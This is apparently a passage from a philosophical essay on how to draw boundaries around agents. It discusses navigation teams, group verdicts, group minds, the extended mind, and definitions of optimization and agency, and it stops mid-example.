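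His other reason is that groups have abilities we can't predict from those of their members. The way the teams handled mistakes is good evidence for this. Seifert and Hutchins watched teams on several ships and found surprisingly high rates of error, but the teams caught and corrected virtually all of the errors themselves. Someone who saw only their final output would not have suspected many. The third bearing partly explains how the teams caught their errors. Two lines would be enough to fix a position, but with three, a bad bearing makes the triangle visibly larger.

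The sailors' careers also help the team catch errors. Novices start by taking bearings and move on to processing them, so the person who receives a suspicious number has usually done the job that produced it. People also overhear one another and correct mistakes in work that isn't their responsibility. The team's reliability depends on who can see whose work and what they know about it, and doesn't require any sailor to be unusually careful.

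The way a group is arranged can also make it perform worse. Hutchins warns that groups don't always do better than individuals, and his computer simulations of communicating networks led him to conclude that more communication is not always better. This supports his claim that we can't predict a team's abilities from those of its members alone. The claim leaves open that we might predict them quite well if we also knew how the members work together.

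The study gives less support to the idea that the team is an agent. Hutchins treats the team as "a cognitive and computational system", and he says that earlier researchers drew their boundaries mainly for analytic convenience. His own wider boundary also depends on what he wants to explain. The team is very good at finding the ship's position, and this competence may belong to the team itself. But its main aim comes from elsewhere, because the conning officer, who is responsible for the ship's movement, decides where the ship should go.

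The ship may also contain a second team that can do the job. In *The Technology of Team Navigation*, an online discussion of an article by Hutchins, someone familiar with US Navy bridges from 1972 to 1987 says that Hutchins's account matches what they saw. They add that another team plotted the position by radar at the same time, for comparison and as a backup in case visibility dropped. If both teams produce the correct position, the smallest-container rule credits the smaller one. That seems odd, particularly if the officer trusts the position because the two teams agree.

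### Three judges and a verdict

A court does seem to reach conclusions of its own, which can differ from its members' conclusions. List (2002) gives an example with three judges and a contract. Let P be the proposition that the defendant did a certain thing, and Q the proposition that the contract forbade it. All three judges accept that the law makes the defendant liable if and only if P and Q are both true.

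| | P | Q | P and Q (liable) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge is consistent, but the majority accepts P, accepts Q and rejects "P and Q". Judges 2 and 3 agree that the defendant isn't liable, but for different reasons, and each is outvoted on their own reason.

Philip Pettit named this problem the discursive dilemma, and he and Christian List proved that it doesn't go away if we choose a cleverer way of voting. For connected propositions like these, no procedure can meet all four of the following conditions:

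- It works for any consistent opinions the members might hold.
- It always gives the group a complete and consistent set of judgements.
- It gives every member's opinions equal weight.
- The group's judgement on each proposition depends only on the members' judgements on that proposition, in the same way for every proposition.

The court must give up at least one of the conditions. It could require a majority large enough to rule out inconsistency, which for three propositions means more than two thirds. With three judges, that means unanimity, and these judges all agree only on the law. The court could instead give one judge extra weight, but this would waste what the others know. List and Pettit prefer to give up the last condition.

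One way to do that is to vote on the premises and deduce the conclusion. The court then accepts P and Q and finds the defendant liable, although two of its three judges disagree. If the court instead votes on the conclusion and adjusts the premises, the defendant wins, but the court has to reject P or Q, and the votes don't determine which. A court that votes on premises can even reach a conclusion that all of its members reject. If liability had three conditions and each judge rejected a different one, every condition would pass by two votes to one, and the court would find the defendant liable.

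List and Pettit argue from this that groups can be agents. They count something as an agent if the best way to explain and predict its behaviour is to treat it as having beliefs and aims and acting on them rationally. A court that gives reasons needs consistent judgements, and majority voting on each question can't guarantee them, so the court needs a procedure that sometimes overrides the majority. We can then no longer work out the court's judgement on liability from the judges' own views on liability. The same judges with the same opinions would reach opposite verdicts under the two procedures. List and Pettit conclude that such a group has judgements of its own, and that we will fail to explain what it does if we treat it as a mere collection of people.

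List and Pettit accept that the members still do all the acting. The judges cast the votes, a clerk writes out the ruling, and a bailiff collects the money. They think a group is just people organised in a certain way, and their claim is about how to explain what those people do. When Judge 2 signs an order against someone she thinks isn't liable, her opinion about the case doesn't explain why she signs it.

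But her respect for the court's rules does explain it. A sceptic can say that three votes and a procedure are enough to produce the order, without a fourth mind. The dilemma does show that we have to know the procedure as well as the votes. It shows that the court is a group agent only if we also accept that anything usefully treated as an agent is one, and someone who thinks agency requires more can reject that definition.

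A more damaging objection is that the judges may not vote sincerely. Suppose the court votes on premises, and Judge 2 cares mostly about the verdict. She believes P, but if she votes against it, P fails by two votes to one and the defendant is found not liable. This is the verdict that she and Judge 3 wanted, so the procedure meant to give the court a mind of its own has made no difference. If the judges cared mostly about the premises, they could defeat a vote on the conclusion in the same way, by voting for liability. List and Pettit acknowledge this problem and suggest encouraging a culture in which members approve of honest voting. Some groups may have such a culture, but whether a court has judgements distinct from those of its members then depends partly on how honest they are with each other, which we can't discover from its constitution.

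Both boundary rules work badly for the court. The minimal-agent rule excludes the court, however it is organised, because it contains judges. The smallest-container rule's answer depends on the voting procedure. If the court votes on the conclusion, Judges 2 and 3 are enough to produce the verdict, however Judge 1 votes. If it votes on the premises, all three are needed, because Judges 1 and 2 form the majority for P and Judges 1 and 3 form the majority for Q. The boundary then includes Judges 2 and 3, who both reject the verdict they helped to produce.

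### A computer with two hundred bodies

Schwitzgebel and Nelson (2023), in *Introspection in Group Minds, Disunities of Consciousness, and Indiscrete Persons*, describe a group whose members, unlike the judges, may be impossible to count. They take the idea from Ann Leckie's science fiction novel *Ancillary Justice*. In their example, a computer called Aleph orbits a planet, and ten platoons of twenty humanoid robots work on the surface, in constant contact with Aleph. They assume that computers can have minds broadly like ours, and that whether a system has a mind depends on how it processes information.

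Some versions of this setup are easy to count:

- If Aleph does all the thinking and the robots only relay sights and sounds, there is one mind.
- If the robots do all the thinking and Aleph only passes on messages, there are 200 minds.
- If they all think, but exchange thin messages that each has to interpret, there are 201 minds.
- If the connections are so fast and rich that it hardly matters whether a step happens in Aleph or in a robot, there is one mind in 201 places.

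Aleph could do all the thinking, like the flotilla's remote controller, or the robots could, like the independent captains. Schwitzgebel and Nelson are interested in the cases between these extremes. Suppose a platoon looks at a field of red and blue flowers. Sixteen robots judge that half of the flowers are blue, and four judge that 70 per cent are. Aleph might go with the majority or take the average, 54 per cent. It sends the result back, and the four dissenting robots might adopt it or compromise between it and their own estimate.

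Actions can be shared in a similar way. A robot forms a plan to pick flower 1, with a strength of 3.4, while a plan to pick flower 2 arrives from Aleph with a strength of 2.6. The robot follows the stronger plan, wherever it came from. In another version, Aleph and the robot each rank the flowers, and the robot picks flower 3, which neither of them ranked first. It is hard to say whose decision that was. Schwitzgebel and Nelson admit that they keep slipping into thinking of Aleph and the robots as either separate minds in communication or parts of one mind. They ask us to imagine a system that is not definitely either.

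To argue that such a system is possible, Schwitzgebel and Nelson imagine two clearly separate minds being connected bit by bit until they are clearly one. It would be surprising if a single extra bit of connection turned two minds into one, so there are probably cases in between that have no definite number of minds. For the same reason, there may be no definite number of people, even if the system definitely contains at least one. They suggest that some actual cases may be like this, such as twins joined at the head whose brains overlap.

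One way to resist is to count bodies, which always gives 201, but Schwitzgebel and Nelson set this aside because they are interested in people as thinking things. Another is to suppose that there is a sudden change at some point, as when cooling water turns to ice. They reply that we have no reason to expect such a change in every possible design, let alone one exactly where one mind becomes many.

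One could also insist that experience is all or nothing, so that there either is or isn't something it is like to be a particular robot. The number of minds would then always be definite, even if nothing in the system's behaviour reveals it. Schwitzgebel and Nelson answer with another case. The 200 robots now share a box of circuits that gives each of them the same 999,999 experiences, and each robot also has one private experience, such as a barely noticeable circle at the edge of its vision. A prankster switches off the private experiences. If the number of minds drops from 200 to one, a tiny change in experience has eliminated 199 minds. If it stays at 200, there are 200 minds with nothing in their experience to distinguish them.

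Both results are uncomfortable, though neither is contradictory. Schwitzgebel and Nelson mostly argue that nobody has given a good reason to expect a sharp line, so a well-supported theory of consciousness that included one could overturn their conclusion. Their conclusion also depends on the assumption that connections between parts determine how many minds there are.

This puzzle about minds is also a problem for drawing boundaries around agents. The minimal-agent rule always gives a definite answer, but that exactness comes from our choice of θ. If we slowly moved processing from the robots to Aleph, the robots' scores might fall from 0.51 to 0.49. The 200 robots would then stop counting as agents, and the boundary would jump outwards to something larger, although hardly anything on the planet had changed. Some practical questions depend on where the boundary falls. Schwitzgebel and Nelson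 ask whether, if a robot throws itself into a volcano on Aleph's instructions, one person has ordered another to commit suicide or a single person has sacrificed a limb.

### When a part defeats the whole

Under the minimal-agent rule, a single stowaway would exclude the flotilla with shared control, though the ten ships alone would still qualify. A part should instead exclude the whole if it explains both the aims and the competence that we credit to the whole. It explains an aim if the whole has that aim because the part does, and a competence if the whole succeeds because of what the part can do.

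The lone inhabitant of the planet meets this condition, because the planet has no aims or skill except hers. The controller on shore defeats the larger system made up of himself and his ships, while the stowaway doesn't defeat any larger system. A group that no part defeats must still meet the definition of agency to count as an agent. For example, no sailor accounts for the navigation team's low rate of uncorrected errors, but a team that takes its destination from someone else may still not be an agent.

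The part has to be an agent in its own right, not just a list of everyone involved. Otherwise "the three judges" would rule out every court as an agent, and the condition would add nothing to the fact that the members do all the acting. If the judges vote sincerely on the premises, no single judge accounts for the verdict, so none of them rules out the court. If Judge 2 votes against her own belief to get the verdict she wants, she accounts for much more of it, though she still needs Judge 3's vote.

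The admiral is harder to place. The fleet blockades the harbour because she wants it to, so she accounts for its aim. If we credit the fleet with good strategy, she accounts for that too, which puts the boundary around her rather than the fleet. But if the blockade succeeds because the captains keep noticing and closing gaps in the line before she can send a signal, she accounts for the aim and only some of the competence. Each gap they close without her strengthens the case for drawing the boundary around the whole fleet.

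## How far the boundary shrinks, and when it grows

The fleet blockades the harbour because the admiral wants it to, but she wants it to because of something in her brain. Her legs got her to the bridge but did none of the planning. So the reasoning for drawing the boundary around the admiral instead of the fleet also seems to support drawing it around her brain, and then around whichever part of her brain does the planning. The shrinking objection is that if the smaller boundary is always the right one, no person is ever the agent.

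Herbert Simon, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, deliberately shrank the boundary part of the way. He suggested viewing a person's own memory as an outside resource, which the "real" inner processes search much as they would search the surroundings. Clark and Chalmers (1998), in *The Extended Mind*, suspect that on this view the mind will "shrink too small for most people's tastes". Taste is a weak argument against the view, so it helps to see exactly where the boundary rules stop the shrinking.

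### One hemisphere or a whole woman?

The woman who lives alone on her planet scores 0.88. A brain by itself does nothing, so before we can score hers we have to give it a life-support interface, a machine that supplies it with blood and connects it to cameras and mechanical arms. Suppose her brain then scores 0.80, and one hemisphere, connected in the same way, scores 0.55. These scores are invented, but the hemisphere's isn't absurd, because surgeons sometimes remove or disconnect a hemisphere to treat severe epilepsy, and many of their patients go on to walk, talk and make plans.

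With θ at 0.5, the minimal-agent rule picks the hemisphere and excludes the brain and the woman, because both contain it. If the other hemisphere also scores 0.55, the rule picks both hemispheres as agents and still excludes the woman. With θ above 0.55 and up to 0.80, the hemisphere falls short and the rule picks the brain. With θ at 0.85, the brain falls short too, and the rule picks the woman.

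A high threshold makes the whole woman the agent, rather than her brain alone, only because her brain can't reach it. A less able islander who scores 0.70 isn't an agent when θ is 0.85, although the region made up of him, his boat and a good set of tools might be. If her brain scores higher than his whole body, brain included, no single θ will draw the boundary around each whole person.

To score any part of a system, we have to decide what to supply from outside, and supplying more favours small parts. If every candidate had to work unaided, the brain and the woman would both score 0. Someone might still attribute the 0.80 to the brain and the machine together, because the machine does the body's work. But the woman needs air, and we leave the air outside her boundary.

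The condition that a part must explain both the aims and the competence of the whole helps with the hemispheres. Neither hemisphere alone explains how the brain gets to 0.80, so neither rules out the brain. But the brain explains most of what the woman wants and can do. A defender of whole people could say that the brain doesn't explain all of her aims, because her hunger and tiredness start elsewhere in her body. That is true, but it is a matter of degree, which the minimal-agent rule has no way to weigh.

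### Putting a price on size

A natural repair is to let a larger system win if it is enough of an improvement. Instead of looking for the smallest system above a threshold, we choose the S that maximises

$$A(S) - \lambda\, c(S),$$

where c(S) is the size of S, and λ is the price, in agency score, of one more unit of size. Here are the results for some invented sizes.

| Candidate system | A(S) | c(S) | Total at λ = 0.02 | Total at λ = 0.2 | Total at λ = 0.6 |
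|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planet | 0.90 | 10 | 0.70 | −1.10 | −5.10 |
| Island | 0.90 | 5 | 0.80 | −0.10 | −2.10 |
| Person | 0.88 | 2 | **0.84** | 0.48 | −0.32 |
| Brain | 0.80 | 1.5 | 0.77 | **0.50** | −0.10 |
| Hemisphere | 0.55 | 1 | 0.53 | 0.35 | **−0.05** |

The lowest λ gives the person, the middle one the brain and the highest one the hemisphere. Extending the boundary is worthwhile if it raises the score by more than λ per unit of added size. Adding the rest of the brain to the hemisphere raises the score by 0.25 and the size by 0.5, a gain of 0.5 per unit. Adding the rest of the body raises the score by 0.08 and the size by another 0.5, a gain of 0.16 per unit, and adding the rest of the island gains only about 0.007 per unit. The best boundary is therefore the person for any λ between about 0.007 and 0.16.

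Unlike the minimal-agent rule, this rule can accept a group of agents as an agent. In the earlier example, the island full of people scores 0.95 because of how they work together, while the most capable of them scores 0.55 alone. With the same sizes and λ at 0.02, the island's total is 0.85 and the person's is 0.51, so the boundary goes around the island. On the island with one inhabitant, the same λ puts the boundary around her, and both answers are sensible.

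The repair has its own faults. If we maximise over the whole world, only one system can be an agent, so Joss would stop being one if he scored 0.87 and Marta scored 0.88. To avoid this, we would have to compare only systems that overlap. The repair also doesn't help with the flotilla with spare ships, because all 120 groups of seven still tie. And when λ is 0.6, every total in the table is negative, so a pebble with a score of 0 and a size of 0.01 has a higher total than the hemisphere.

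The harder problem is to justify a particular λ. We could calibrate it by choosing a λ that gives the right answer in cases nobody doubts, then applying it to the doubtful ones. But this assumes that people are agents, and the acceptable range depends on how we measure size. Suppose we use kilograms, and the woman weighs 60 with a brain of 1.4. Including the rest of her body now adds 0.08 to the score and 58.6 kilograms to the size, so her brain alone scores higher than she does whenever λ is above about 0.0014 per kilogram. The brain also scores higher than one of its hemispheres until λ reaches about 0.36. The highest λ at which the brain scores best is now about 260 times the lowest, up from about three times under the previous measure.

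A practical purpose would be a better justification. If someone has to guard or restrain an agent, every extra piece of it takes effort, and λ could be the rate at which that effort is worth making. Alternatively, if we could measure both agency and size in bits of description, we wouldn't have to choose a conversion rate. That would require a definition of agency in bits, which the scores in the table aren't based on. Somebody could at least estimate a guard's λ, but it is specific to the guard's job, and a doctor treating the same woman may need a different one.

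### The limit of absolute control

Engineers who build learning systems routinely put the boundary inside the body. In the chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* of *Reinforcement Learning*, Sutton and Barto (2018) follow the rule that anything the agent can't change arbitrarily is outside the agent. The boundary marks the limit of the agent's "absolute control, not of its knowledge". Knowing exactly how a Rubik's cube works doesn't bring it inside the boundary, because we may still be unable to solve it.

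Sutton and Barto give the example of a robot that collects empty drink cans in an office. At each step, the agent checks whether the battery is high or low, then chooses to search for cans, wait for someone to bring one, or go back to recharge. The battery is inside the robot but belongs to the environment, because the agent can't simply set it to "high". For the same reason, they place a robot's motors and a person's muscles, skeleton and sense organs in the environment. Like Legg and Hutter, they also place rewards there, even when the body computes them.

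Read strictly, the rule excludes more than the woman's muscles. She can't forget a name at will or decide not to be hungry, so her memory and appetite are also outside the agent. Only whatever selects her next action remains. This fits Sutton and Barto's usage, since they use "agent" to mean only the learner and decision maker. But their rule won't help us find an agent, because we need to know what the agent is before we can ask what it controls.

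Sutton and Barto also allow the boundary to be drawn in different places for different purposes. To teach a robot arm to move smoothly, an engineer might take the voltages at each motor as the actions. To run a vat of bacteria, the actions might be target temperatures, which the agent passes to a lower-level controller. In one exercise, they ask where to draw the boundary for someone driving a car. The driver's actions could be muscle twitches, movements of the pedals and steering wheel, the turning force on the tyres, or choices of where to go. They ask whether there is a fundamental reason to prefer one of these or whether the choice is free. In practice, they say, choosing the states, actions and rewards for a task settles the boundary.

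This freedom complicates proofs that a learning method works. *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary* shows that the same analysis may give different performance guarantees for two equivalent descriptions of a problem. Jiang avoids this by analysing one well-known algorithm in a way that gives the same result wherever the boundary is drawn. For that kind of question, it is better to use an analysis that doesn't depend on the boundary than to look for the correct boundary.

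The boundary can also move outwards. Gupta (2024), in *The Agent-Environment Boundary*, suggests that the division between actions and observations can change as an agent comes to control and understand more of its environment. A learner driver, for example, chooses how hard to press the pedal and then watches what the car does. After a few years, she simply changes lanes, barely thinking about the pedals, and the car has become something she acts with rather than something she observes. She still lacks absolute control, since the car could slide on ice. A boundary that grows with skill therefore has to rest on a weaker standard, such as reliable control.

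We can test how far an agent's influence reaches if we already know which actions are its own. Liu (2026), in *Discovering What You Can Control*, proposes that a learning system intervene on its own actions and then check statistically which features of its surroundings respond. Intervening helps separate cause from correlation. People who carry umbrellas tend to get rained on, for example, but watching them won't show whether the umbrellas cause the rain. The features that respond to the system's interventions are under its influence, which is much less than absolute control.

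Other agents can give an agent control or take it away. Suppose Marta closes the sluice gate every morning and Joss opens it on nine evenings out of ten, so the valley stays flooded overnight one time in ten. If Joss starts coming only every other evening, it stays flooded half the time, although Marta and the gate haven't changed. Malenfant (2026), in *Reinforcing the World's Edge*, handles such cases by averaging over what the other agents do and counting the result as part of the environment. If the others keep to fixed habits within each round, this describes exactly what the remaining agent will experience, whatever it does.

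In Malenfant's equations, Marta's possible actions and observations stay the same from round to round when the others learn, and only the probabilities beyond them change. It would therefore be more accurate to say that her environment changes than to conclude, as Malenfant does, that the boundary moves. Malenfant also derives how long a pattern common to an agent's successes is guaranteed to last. Under the paper's assumptions, if the others learn half as fast, the guarantee lasts about twice as long. If Marta's boundary grew to include the water whenever Joss was idle, it would shrink again once he regained his enthusiasm.

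### Otto and his notebook

Control can depend on an object that a person carries, and not only on skill that reaches outwards. In Barack and Jaegle's version of the story, Otto finds his way through Manhattan without a notebook, but in Clark and Chalmers's original he has Alzheimer's disease and writes down everything he learns in one. When he hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, he looks in the notebook, reads that the museum is on 53rd Street, and walks there. His counterpart Inga, who has a normal memory, hears about the exhibition, remembers the address, and walks there too.

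Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before he opened the notebook, just as Inga believed it before she thought about it. They hold that information counts as a belief because of the role it plays, and the notebook plays the role in Otto's life that memory plays in Inga's. They add a twin who is identical to Otto from the skin inwards but whose notebook says 51st Street. The twin walks to 51st Street, and the easiest explanation is that he and Otto have different beliefs because their notebooks differ.

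The same reasoning applies to quicker processes. In the computer game Tetris, players fit falling shapes into gaps. Clark and Chalmers report Kirsh and Maglio's finding that turning a shape by 90 degrees takes about 1,000 milliseconds in the mind but about 300 with a button, including the time to select the button. Players often press the button to find out whether a shape will fit. If an implant in the brain did the turning, we would call the turning part of their thinking, so Clark and Chalmers ask why we shouldn't say the same when players use the button.

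One reason not to count a man's notebook as part of him is that a real ability should go wherever its owner goes, and it is easy to separate a man from his notebook. The same reason supported drawing the boundary around the woman instead of her island. Clark and Chalmers grant that the portable resources of brain and body are interesting in their own right, but they think what matters is whether a resource is reliably available. An engineer who always wears a slide rule on his belt can rely on it as much as he needs to. The brain's abilities are not always available either, such as when people are asleep or drunk.

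They don't extend the mind to everything within reach. Otto's notebook has four features that make it a clear case:

- He rarely acts without it when it would be relevant.
- He can get at the information easily.
- He trusts what he reads there automatically.
- He put the information there because he once consciously accepted it.

Clark and Chalmers are unsure whether the fourth test is necessary, and they accept that intermediate cases may have no definite answer. The internet will usually fail several of the tests.

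They then use the shrinking objection to argue for expansion. If the notebook isn't part of Otto because he isn't currently thinking about what it contains, then by the same reasoning most of Inga's beliefs aren't part of her, and the self shrinks to whatever is passing through the mind at the moment. They prefer to say that Otto is a system made up of a body and some outside resources.

If Otto reaches the threshold without his notebook, the minimal-agent rule leaves the notebook out, however much he relies on it. A penalty on size can include it. Suppose the notebook has a size of 0.05 and raises his score from 0.60 to 0.75. That is a gain of 3 per unit of size, so the penalty rule includes the notebook at every value of λ in the table. If the rest of Otto's body gains him only 0.16 per unit, as the woman's does, then at λ = 0.2 the rule leaves out his legs and keeps his notebook.

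### Coupled to a mind, or part of one

In *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, Adams and Aizawa argue against Clark that two things can be closely connected without one being part of the other. For example, the nerve cells that lead to a muscle make it contract, but they aren't part of the muscle. Adams and Aizawa call the step from "connected to a thinker" to "part of the thinker" the coupling-constitution fallacy. To illustrate it, they ask "Why did the pencil think that 2 + 2 = 4?" and attribute to Clark the answer that it was coupled to a mathematician. The same step would make a rock part of anyone who constantly consulted and trusted it.

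They think we first need a mark of the cognitive, meaning an account of what makes a process cognitive. Part of their own account is that cognition involves representations whose meaning doesn't come from social convention. The words in Otto's notebook mean what they do because English speakers use them that way, but his thoughts have meaning without any such agreement. They admit that psychology has no well-established theory on this point. As Piredda (2017) notes in *The Mark of the Cognitive and the Coupling-Constitution Fallacy*, they accept that cognition could in principle extend beyond the body, but deny that it actually does.

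Their evidence is that brains and gadgets process information differently, which they say is why brains can handle language and recognise faces while phones and cameras can't. Phones now do both, which weakens this part of their case. The underlying claim may still be right, since two systems can do the same job in different ways, but a device's abilities no longer show how much its workings differ from a brain's.

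Clark replies in *Coupling, Constitution and the Cognitive Kind* that much of the dispute comes from each side misunderstanding the other, and that minds like ours can extend into the world without any new technology. The original argument seems to survive the charge of fallacy. Clark and Chalmers include the notebook because it does the job of a memory, and the coupling matters only because the notebook must be reliably available to do that job. The joke about the pencil also proves too little, because no single nerve cell thinks that 2 + 2 = 4 either, yet nerve cells are part of a mathematician.

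The role has to be described at the right level of detail, however, and Adams and Aizawa have a point here. Clark suggests that one framework of storing, transforming and retrieving information might cover both Otto's notebook and his biological memory. Adams and Aizawa answer that the possibility of such a framework isn't evidence that one exists, and that Clark should produce an actual law that covers both. The notebook and the memory both deliver an address, but they may have little in common when described in the detail a psychologist would use to describe how people learn and forget.

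In *Cognitive Spread*, Zed Adams (not Fred Adams, Aizawa's co-author) and Maher take a position between the two. They deny that the main argument for the extended mind is fallacious, but they agree that only some connected systems think as a whole. To do so, they argue, the whole system must deal in meanings and take responsibility for doing so. If the notebook has the wrong address, Otto might say "I was wrong" or "my notebook was wrong", as a tourist would blame a guidebook. The first reply fits their condition better, but it brings back the problem of who is speaking, because the part that speaks for the whole is the part we would have picked out as the agent anyway.

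The resource may even be another agent. Clark and Chalmers mention the basketball coach John Wooden, who rarely remembered a name, and his wife Nell, who rarely forgot one. They see no objection in principle to one partner's beliefs serving the other as Otto's notebook serves Otto. John's boundary would then include part of Nell and overlap with hers, though we would still count two agents.

### What belongs to an agent in context

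Barack and Jaegle's specificity condition tests which external things count as part of the agent. It excludes oxygen, which Otto needs for every type of task, but includes a notebook of directions.

The notebook that Clark and Chalmers describe does not clearly meet the specificity condition. Otto consults it about museums, and presumably also about recipes and birthdays, so it is present in nearly everything he does, as oxygen is. Clark and Chalmers include the notebook because it is a constant in his life, and the specificity condition seems to exclude it for the same reason. Barack and Jaegle could reply that only the page with the museum's address matters for his trip there. But then the boundary of Otto's extended system would change with his task, including one page when he goes to the museum and a different page when he cooks.

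How we classify tasks also affects where the boundary falls. Manhattan's street grid helps Otto find the museum, so it belongs to the system if navigation is a single type of task. But the grid also helps people deliver parcels and drive taxis, and if we count these as separate types of task, it looks like part of the background. Barack and Jaegle claim only that their conditions handle a range of central cases, not that they are necessary or sufficient.

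They also consider whether every change of surroundings creates a new system. If so, Otto with his notebook in the morning would be a different bearer of intelligence from Otto with his notebook in the evening. They answer by comparing this to fitting a straight line, y = mx + b, to data. The values of x and y vary along a single line, whereas changing m or b gives a different line. Similarly, some features of an agent's surroundings can vary while the agent-in-context stays the same, and others can't. They think there are grounds for this distinction, but they don't say which features can vary without creating a new system, and we would need to know that to draw the boundary.

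Their view also limits any rule that relies on scores. They imagine Fred, a master maker of stone axes, and George, who lives in the year 3000 and makes tool parts by pressing buttons on a machine that would run without him. They argue that it makes no sense to ask which of two such agents is more intelligent, because their abilities belong to different contexts. If they are right, we can still compare Otto with and without his notebook on the same walk, and perhaps a woman with her own brain on the same fishing trip. But we can't apply one θ or one λ to Fred, George and everyone in between.

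## Finding the part that makes the difference

Fred and George are hard to compare because they live in different circumstances. We can avoid this problem by changing one thing in a single setting and observing what else changes. To find out what keeps the lone woman's water tank full, we could take away her boat for a month, and then take away the woman. If such experiments work, we could find the agent without choosing a threshold or a size penalty.

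We need to know what activity we are trying to interrupt. Flint's *The ground of optimization* defines an *optimizing system* as one that tends to move from a wide range of starting points towards a much smaller set of target configurations, and keeps doing so when something disturbs it on the way. One of his examples is a team of builders sealed in a chamber with food, bricks and a blueprint. If somebody knocks down a wall, the builders rebuild it and still finish the house. A table of moving billiard balls isn't an optimizing system, because nudging one ball changes where they all come to rest.

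*Defining optimization*, a companion page to *Optimizer*, warns that no formal definition is generally accepted. A bottle cap is a difficult case because it greatly restricts where the water in a bottle can go, yet nobody thinks of it as an optimizer. Flint's definition excludes the capped bottle because the water starts inside and stays there, and nothing brings back a drop that gets out.

Flint deliberately counts the builders and the bricks as one system. A ball in a valley rolls to the bottom from wherever we put it, so the ball and valley are already an optimizing system. If we add a robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom, the ball can also get past a barrier across the slope. Flint can say that the robot makes the optimization more robust without deciding whether the robot or the valley is responsible for it. But this doesn't tell us which part of a system is the agent. The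 planet with one inhabitant tends towards a mended roof and a full tank, and Flint's definition applies to the planet, not to the inhabitant.

Flint thinks an optimizing system often has no separate part that does the optimizing. Daniel Filan had asked whether a man's liver is an optimizer for making money, since he would earn nothing without it. Flint compares this to asking whether a planet or its star is "doing the orbiting", and recommends replacing the concept of an optimizer with that of the whole optimizing system. A tree also has no part that does the growing separately from the part that grows. Even its DNA doesn't qualify, because it needs the rest of the cell to do anything, and changing it in a few cells hardly affects the tree.

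Some systems do divide, though. In Flint's example, a robot moving a vase can cope with many changes to the vase, but a small change to its own wiring may disable it. He calls the extent to which a system divides in this way its *duality*. The woman's planet has high duality, so the comparison with orbits doesn't show that we are wrong to look for an agent there.

### Changing one region at a time

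*Optimizer* suggests comparing two states of the world that differ only in one region. If one state leads to optimization and the other doesn't, that is good evidence that we can attribute the optimization to that region.

Suppose one state has the woman in it and the other has 60 litres of seawater in her place. The roof gets mended in the first state and rots in the second, so she passes the test. If we swap a patch of sand on the far side of the planet for another patch, the roof gets mended either way, so the sand fails.

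But the island also passes the test, because replacing the whole island replaces her. To exclude it, we could credit only the smallest region that makes the difference, but that region is much smaller than a person. If we replace the oxygen in her hut with nitrogen while she sleeps, nobody mends the roof, so the oxygen passes. So do her liver and a few grams of her brainstem. The test identifies what the optimization depends on, which includes much more than the agent.

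The result also depends on what we put in the region. The patch of sand passes the test if we replace it with a large enough bomb. We could allow only harmless replacements, but then we need to know what counts as harmless and to whom.

Spare capacity causes the opposite problem. Suppose the woman has a sister, and each of them would mend the roof if the other didn't. Removing either sister makes no difference to the roof, so neither passes. In the flotilla where any seven of the ten ships can find the course, we have to remove four ships to stop it. There are

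$$\binom{10}{4} = 210$$

ways to choose four, so the test credits 210 overlapping groups, none of which could steer through the strait without help. The minimal-agent rule at least picked groups of seven, which could.

Regions can also pass the test individually but fail it in combination. *Optimizer* notes that changing any single part of a state might start the optimization, but changing more than one part would not. For example, a heater with a thermostat might have a switch at each end of a corridor, wired so that flipping either switch turns the heater on but flipping both leaves it off.

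We could look for changes that redirect the system instead of stopping it. Flint calls a system retargetable if a microscopic change would give it a different target while leaving it just as robust. Flipping one sign in the robot's code, for example, might make it push the ball to the top of the valley. This test excludes the oxygen, since no small change to the oxygen would make the woman build a chapel instead of mending her roof. But changing a few words in a letter from her mother might, so the letter would pass the test even though it is only a piece of paper.

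### The view from far away

Wentworth's *Optimization at a Distance* (2022) starts by representing the world as a graph of causes and effects and drawing an agent's boundary as a cut through it. Arrows that cross the cut inwards are observations, and those that cross it outwards are actions. But if we draw the cut at a person's skin, every collision between their hair and the air becomes an action. The cut also seems to move, since people often identify with their car while driving. And we could draw a cut around a rock and say that it wants to do exactly what it does.

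Wentworth's solution is to count something as an agent only if it optimizes things far away from itself, with many steps of cause and effect in between. Most details are lost over such a distance, leaving a fairly small summary. He suggests defining actions and observations as the contents of this summary. Suppose the woman raises a flag to warn a passing ship about a reef. The ship's captain can see the flag but not the movements of her hair. It makes no difference to the captain whether we draw the boundary around the woman, the woman and her flag, or her whole hut.

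He considers an objection, which is that an agent's preferences about distant things can be rewritten as preferences about its own actions. Let u(X) be the value of some distant outcome X. We can then give each action A the value

$$u'(A) = E[\,u(X) \mid do(A)\,],$$

which is the average value of X when we set the action to A. An agent that optimizes something distant therefore also optimizes something close by. Wentworth replies that the reverse doesn't always hold. The rock "optimizes" its own behaviour, but this need not amount to optimizing anything else. He says plainly that he hasn't yet shown that some systems optimize at a distance and others don't.

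This approach makes many choices of boundary unimportant, which helps when 1,024 combinations of woman and furniture all answer the same letters. It is less helpful for counting agents. A village downstream of Marta and Joss's valley receives only the water that gets through the gate, so a summary of what reaches the village may not show that two people were quarrelling over the gate.

It also doesn't settle the case of the person who presses buttons according to a rock's internal state. When a commenter raised this case, Wentworth replied that some boundaries are clearly more natural than others, but that his post gave only groundwork and necessary conditions. He wrote that one missing condition was that the optimization should survive changes in the environment. For example, we could rewire the buttons and see whether the person or the rock adjusts.

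### Systems that would adapt

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, base their definition of an agent on this kind of experiment. They define agents as systems that would behave differently if their actions affected the world differently. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe stops water very well, but it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets prices to maximise profit would change them if its customers became more sensitive to price and the firm learned about it.

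In the regional test, we change a part and see whether the outcome changes. Kenton and colleagues instead change how the outcome depends on the part, and see whether the part changes in response. If the fish on the reef became poisonous and the woman found out, she would fish elsewhere, but the oxygen in her hut would not change. If we rewired the buttons, the rock's state would stay the same. The person is an agent with respect to the buttons if she would then put the rock down. If she would follow the rock whatever the buttons did, neither she nor the rock is an agent with respect to them.

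Their main example is a mouse on a row of three squares. It starts in the middle and chooses left or right, but there is ice, so it goes the way it chose with probability p = 0.75 and slips the other way otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9 and on the left otherwise. The mouse gets 1 if it finds the cheese and 0 if it doesn't. If it chooses right, its chance of finding the cheese is

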